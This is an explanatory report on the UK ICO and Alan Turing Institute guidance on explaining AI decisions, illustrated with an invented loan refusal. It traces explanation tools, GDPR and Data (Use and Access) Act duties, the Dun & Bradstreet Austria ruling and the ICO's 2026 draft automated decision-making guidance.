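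The letter puts the rationale and responsibility explanations first. It includes some of the data explanation because Ms Ellis is well placed to spot a mistake in her own record. The tests are on the website, as a second layer. One test should examine how the model treats younger applicants, who have had less time to build up years in a job.

### Whether the tools describe the model correctly

If the bank had used a random forest, it could still have rerun the model with no missed payments and reported the result exactly. But the claim that missed payments were the main reason would have come from a tool such as LIME or SHAP. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes critics' objection that such tools only approximate a black box's reasoning and do not replicate it.

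An approximation can mislead people even when it names the right factors. Suppose a bank's black-box model rejects only applicants with both missed payments and high debts. A linear approximation gives each factor its own weight, so the bank tells an applicant that both counted against her. She may conclude that she has to fix both, when fixing either would be enough.

The ICO concedes much of this in Task 3, where it describes the tools as often being "imperfect approximations" and warns against relying on them too much. It asks organisations to aim for fidelity, meaning a close match with the system's behaviour, and to tell staff and recipients about the limits. The problem should also arise less often because the ICO prefers interpretable models for decisions based on social data.

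This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves organisations to decide how much fidelity is enough. A surrogate can agree with the black box on nearly every case and still rely on different inputs. The ICO notes that models with very different important inputs may fit the same data equally well. Researchers offer little help in settling the matter. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* argues that the field needs clear definitions, required properties such as faithfulness to the model, and evaluations suited to an explanation's purpose.

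Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, call the guidance one of the most comprehensive policy documents on the subject but want a stricter rule. They argue that in law enforcement, finance and healthcare, after-the-fact explanations should be a last resort, if regulators allow them at all. They have a commercial interest, since they run a company that develops an alternative. They also complain that policy rarely distinguishes after-the-fact explanations from models that are interpretable to begin with, although Task 3 of the guidance does so at length.

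Hatherley and colleagues defend using the tools in medicine. Their use is easier to defend there than in lending, because a doctor can compare an explanation with the scan and with what they know about the patient. Ms Ellis could check the figures in her letter but not how a black box had used them. For a decision like hers, the bank should use the simple model unless it can show that a complex one is much more accurate.

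### Large language models

The guidance predates the widespread use of large language models, which generate text. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute meant it to apply to all the main kinds of machine learning but concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict something specific, such as whether a borrower will default.

The organisational advice also applies well to language models. A bank that used one to assess applications could still train its staff, send layered letters and offer a human review. Keeping a version history would matter more, since the supplier might update the model. Explaining the training data would be harder. Witzel and colleagues, who otherwise do not cover generative AI, note that outsiders know little about what these models were trained on.

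Getting reasons out of the model is the hardest part. The loan formula has three inputs that each mean something by themselves, but a language model's inputs are fragments of text, and a list of the most influential fragments is rarely a reason. The bank could ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation would also be generated text and might not describe how the model produced the answer.

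The ICO's advice on self-explaining systems is the part of the guidance closest to the case of a language model explaining its own reasons. One such system is an image classifier with a second component that writes a sentence about each result. The ICO warns that these systems can falsely reassure people, especially if they seem humanlike, and says that people must be able to understand the component that produces the explanation. A language model's account of its own reasons does not meet that condition, because the model producing it is itself a black box.

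A bank could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to read documents. The model could extract missed payments and income from bank statements, and a simple formula could then predict the risk. Ms Ellis could check the extracted figures, and the bank would know exactly how each one affected the prediction.

### Use since 2020

*Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* (Hackston, 2021) reports that the ICO reviewed the guidance after a year by consulting 56 organisations that use AI and personal data to make decisions about customers, including small firms, public bodies and technology companies. They found the guidance useful and clear but too long, and some thought parts of it suited large organisations better than small ones. The ICO responded with a short version, *Explaining decisions made with AI summary*, and promised to add case studies.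 Hackston concludes that the guidance was having a "material impact" on the participants, but gives no example of an explanation that had improved. The ICO was also reviewing its own work, and did not consult the people who receive these organisations' decisions.

The Turing produced training material to encourage uptake. *Explaining decisions made with AI: A workbook* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) summarises the guidance and provides a group exercise on machine learning in children's social care. It draws on two workshops that the Turing, the ICO and Manchester Metropolitan University held in January 2021 for people from the public and private sectors. Leslie and Briggs created the case for the exercise, so it shows how to practise the method, not how a council used it.

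When the ICO updated its broader guidance on AI and data protection in 2023, it added a chapter on transparency but left its main advice on that subject in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, as the law firm Wiggin explains in *Information Commissioner's Office updates Guidance on "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Data Protection"*. An organisation that follows the ICO's general advice on AI will therefore come across the joint guidance.

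Other bodies mostly point readers to the guidance. The UK government added it to its website in January 2025, and the NHS includes a summary of its three parts among its AI resources. The NHS Learning Hub also lists it under *Artificial Intelligence*, where no user has rated it. In New Zealand, AI Forum NZ's *Introduce Standardised Model & Decision Documentation* recommends it as support material. These listings show that the guidance is easy to find and that other organisations respect it, but not that anyone followed it.

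Tsakalakis and colleagues designed their typology for "explainability-by-design". Like the ICO's "explanation-by-design", this involves planning explanations before a system is in use. Their two pilots come closer to real decisions than the workbook does. Evidence from the people who receive explanations would be stronger. For example, a study could compare how many refused applicants could name the main reason for the refusal, or found a mistake in their data, before and after a lender adopted the guidance.

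## The legal duty to explain, from the GDPR of 2018 to the reforms of 2026

The bank in the invented example gave Ms Ellis its reasons, as the guidance recommends. Whether the law also required this depends on how much Sam Reid, the lending officer, contributed to the decision. The GDPR specifies what organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan or a welfare benefit. If a human is meaningfully involved, those specific rules do not apply, and the case for an explanation rests on general principles.

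### The ICO's reading of the GDPR

In the ICO's *Legal framework*, the guidance's chapter on the law, the regulator argues that organisations have to explain both kinds of decision.

For solely automated decisions, the ICO starts from Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which oblige an organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request. Until February 2026, Article 22 prohibited these decisions, with some exceptions. Where an exception applied, people could obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

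None of these articles mentions an explanation of the decision. Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have, but it is part of the GDPR's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles and is not binding. The ICO infers a right to an explanation from Articles 15 and 22, because people need to know the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

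When a decision has meaningful human involvement, the ICO says that data protection law "still expects you to explain it". It bases this on fairness, transparency and accountability, principles that apply to all use of personal data. The ICO considers a decision unlikely to be fair if the person gets no explanation, because this may limit their autonomy. It also considers an organisation unlikely to be transparent if it conceals how and why it made the decision. Accountability requires the organisation to show that it complies with the law, and one way to do so is to explain the decision and keep a record of the explanation.

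The argument does not fully support that conclusion. If an explanation is only one way to show accountability, a bank could choose another, such as keeping records of its tests. The transparency principle supports the conclusion best, since it is hard to be open about why a decision went against someone without giving a reason. But the principle does not specify how detailed the reason must be.

| What the ICO expected in 2020 | Legal source | Status |
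|---|---|---|
| Tell people in advance about solely automated decisions and their logic | Articles 13 and 14 | Express law |
| Give the same information on request | Article 15 | Express law |
| Offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision | Article 22 | Express law |
| Explain a particular solely automated decision afterwards | Articles 15 and 22, read with Recital 71 | The ICO's inference |
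| Explain a decision in which a human took a meaningful part | Fairness, transparency and accountability principles | The ICO's inference |

Other laws also give organisations reason to explain their decisions. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and disability, and the ICO advises organisations to tell people, in a form they can use, that a decision was not discriminatory. People can also ask a court to review a public body's decision on the grounds that it was illegal, irrational or improperly made, which is easier if they know the reasons for it. Some of the clearest legal wording on reasons applies to the intelligence services, which people can ask for "knowledge of the reasoning underlying the processing", though a national security exemption may block the request.

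### Is there a right to an explanation?

Legal scholars were arguing about the ICO's first inference before the GDPR took effect. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, distinguishes an account of how a system works in general from the reasons for a particular decision. Organisations must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain someone's data, usually before any decision has been made, so it can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and the paper gives them the same meaning, even though people can request information under Article 15 after a decision. It also cites the drafting history. The European Parliament had proposed a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentions one only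 in the recital.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and that it should at least allow them to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be kept separate from explaining a particular decision. A trained model usually gives the same output for the same inputs, so someone who understands the model and knows their own inputs can work out why they got their result.

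This last point is true of the bank's loan formula, which Ms Ellis could use to calculate her own score. It is less convincing for a random forest with hundreds of trees, because any general description simple enough for her to follow would reveal little about her case. Selbst and Powles's argument from purpose is better. Wachter and her co-authors read the drafting history correctly, but on their account people have a right to contest decisions without a right to know what to contest.

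Wachter and her co-authors also identified a gap that remains even under the other side's reading. Article 22 covered only solely automated decisions, so an organisation might avoid it by adding a human to the process.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The EU's Court of Justice addressed the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. Austria's data protection authority ordered the credit company to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. After further litigation, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what Article 15 required.

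The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Ms Ellis's letter does this by giving her risk with one missed payment and with none.

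The Court ruled that a company cannot simply refuse access by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law also may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The ruling clearly improves on the 2020 guidance, which lets an organisation decide for itself what to withhold as long as it records why.

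UK courts do not have to follow the judgment, because it came after the Brexit transition period ended in December 2020. They may take it into account, and could find its reasoning persuasive because the ICO still expects organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", the phrase that the Court interpreted. The ruling would not help someone if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision about them, since this part of Article 15 covers only automated decisions.

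### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

While the Court was strengthening the right in the EU, the UK was rewriting its own rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) became law on 19 June 2025 and replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

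- Article 22A defines the decisions that the rules cover, which are significant ones taken with "no meaningful human involvement".
- Article 22B restricts decisions that use special category data, which is sensitive information such as a person's health, ethnicity or religion.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every solely automated significant decision.
- Article 22D lets the government make regulations that refine the definitions and safeguards.

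Under the old Article 22, an organisation could make a solely automated significant decision only with the person's explicit consent, a contract that made the decision necessary, or authorisation in law. It now needs one of these only if the decision uses special category data, even in part. In that case, if it relies on a contract or legal authorisation, there must also be a substantial public interest, as the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains. An organisation also cannot base a solely automated significant decision on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of approved public-interest purposes for which it need not weigh the effects on the person. Within these limits, a bank can automate loan refusals if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides the safeguards.

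Under Article 22C, people must be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision, as under the old Article 22. They must also be given information about the decisions an organisation has taken about them, which the old article did not mention. The DUAA made automated decisions easier to take, but it also put into binding law something close to what Recital 71 had only suggested.

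Parliament used the word "information" rather than "explanation" in the new wording, so an organisation could argue that it complies by telling someone only that a computer refused their application.

### The draft guidance of March 2026

The ICO rejects that reading in draft guidance that it published on 31 March 2026 and consulted on until 29 May. The draft calls significant decisions that are solely automated "automated decision-making", or ADM. In the chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO asks for "decision-specific information about the actual outcome". An organisation cannot simply repeat its privacy notice, the general statement of how it uses personal data. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified.

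The draft overlaps with four of the guidance's six explanation types. Telling people which factors contributed to a decision is a rationale explanation, and telling them about data from other organisations is a data explanation. Organisations must also tell people the decision's actual impact and how to challenge it, which correspond to the impact and responsibility types. The ICO does not list bias tests or safety tests among the information due after a decision, so an employer could no longer answer a rejected applicant with only an account of its bias testing, at least if the decision was solely automated.

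Some of the draft resembles the minimum list that Tsakalakis and colleagues cite. The ICO says organisations should have an audit trail of key decision points and should understand why the system rejected any alternatives it considered. But it presents these mainly as things to record, and does not clearly require organisations to share them.

The ICO now uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, which ought to prevent the confusion that respondents to the 2019 draft reported. But the new draft is inconsistent on the most important point, and the final version needs to settle on one word. Organisations "should" explain how and why they reached a decision about a specific person, but a few lines later they "must" give a concise explanation of the decision's rationale.

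The draft is also stricter about human involvement than many organisations may expect. The person reviewing a decision must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, and spot checks are not enough because they would leave decisions about some people unchecked.

Sam Reid might not pass this test. Reid looked into Ms Ellis's short time in her job, but according to the letter, the bank refuses loans when the risk is above 50%. If lending officers can never depart from that limit, Reid had no power to approve the loan with a score of 69% or 77%, and the decision was probably solely automated. The letter would need little change, because it already gives the factors, the figures, their sources and a route to review. It also promises a review within 14 days, which is better than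 the draft's limit of one month, which the bank could extend to three for a complex request.

If Reid did have real discretion, Article 22C would not apply, and Ms Ellis would depend on the principles that the ICO relied on in 2020. The 2020 guidance is therefore most useful in cases that the new law does not cover. The difference between the two cases could also tempt organisations to claim more human involvement than they have.

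### What employers told candidates

The ICO found something close to this in recruitment, although the employers seem to have been mistaken more often than evasive. Its report *Recruitment rewired*, published with the draft guidance, describes what more than 30 employers told the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. Many were probably making solely automated decisions. Some used scores to reject candidates automatically and still believed a human was meaningfully involved.

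Candidates generally knew that employers were using automated tools, because they had to play games or answer a chatbot. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, most of the privacy information it reviewed did not explain the tools well enough. Some employers gave only general descriptions or referred candidates to the supplier's privacy policy.

The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* gives several examples:

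- One employer scored CVs and written applications to decide which ones managers should look at first. Its privacy policy stated only that screening "may be automated", and candidates received no further information before or after the decision.
- Another used games to profile candidates' behaviour and decide whom to interview. Its privacy notice described their rights and linked to a form for requesting a human review, but the employer never directed candidates to the notice or told them anything about their own results.
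- A third used a chatbot for first interviews. Its emails gave candidates information about the decision and offered human intervention, but the employer had no process for handling requests.

A good explanation is not enough by itself. The third employer gave its candidates more information than the other employers did, but no one was ready to act on their objections.

The ICO thinks many employers confused two duties. An organisation must give people the information in a privacy notice when it collects their data, and Article 22C separately requires it to give them information about the decision itself. Under Article 15, it must also provide information when someone asks for their data. This timing fits the 2020 guidance, which recommends explaining the system before the decision and the result afterwards.

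Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried decisions. The ICO does not claim to know why. The lack of queries is weak evidence that candidates were satisfied, since many did not know how the employer had decided or that they could object.

These findings come from conversations with employers who volunteered, not from an audit, and the ICO did not study what happened to candidates. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than average, so practice elsewhere could be worse. Most of the conversations took place under the old law. The ICO thinks the new safeguards clarify the old ones, so it applies similar expectations to both periods. This is reasonable for human intervention, which the old Article 22 required, but for information about specific decisions it again depends on the ICO's reading of Recital 71.

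*Recruitment rewired* also casts doubt on official figures for how common these decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's effects, cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using ADM in 2024. It attributes the low figure to continued human involvement in many systems. But the businesses classified themselves, and if they made the same mistake as the employers in *Recruitment rewired*, the true figure is higher.

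### The guidance's status and the statutory code

The 2020 guidance remains online. By December 2025 the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute had added a notice that it was under review because of the DUAA and might change. The guidance's legal chapter describes Article 22 as it stood before the reform. A reader who relied on that chapter would think an automated loan refusal still needs one of the old exceptions, and would miss the express duty to provide information about the decision. The advice on how to explain a decision is still usable because it does not depend on the old wording.

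The ICO has not announced a date for revising the guidance. In July 2026, the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, did not include it. The ICO still refers to the guidance, however. On 8 October 2026 it asked for evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or buying on someone's behalf. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO named the 2020 guidance as one of four existing pieces of guidance it was building on.

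The final guidance on automated decisions is late by some accounts. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), a law firm's advisory, put its publication in the summer, but the ICO's own list gave winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. By then, an Information Commission with a board had replaced the single Information Commissioner. It took over on 30 September with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The advertising report uses the name Information Commission's Office, which keeps the initials ICO.

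Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 (SI 2026/425) also require the regulator to prepare a statutory code on the use of personal data, including children's data, in AI and automated decision-making. Arnold & Porter expect it to take effect in 2027. In a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), the minister, Ian Murray, told a parliamentary committee that the code would be non-binding guidance. It would be non-binding in that breaking it would not in itself be unlawful, but because it is statutory it will carry more weight with courts and the regulator than the 2020 guidance does.

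The code also covers more than Article 22C, because it deals with AI as well as solely automated decisions. The regulator could therefore use the code to state what organisations owe people such as Ms Ellis when a human has real discretion. The regulator does not appear to have said whether it will, or whether the code will replace the 2020 guidance.
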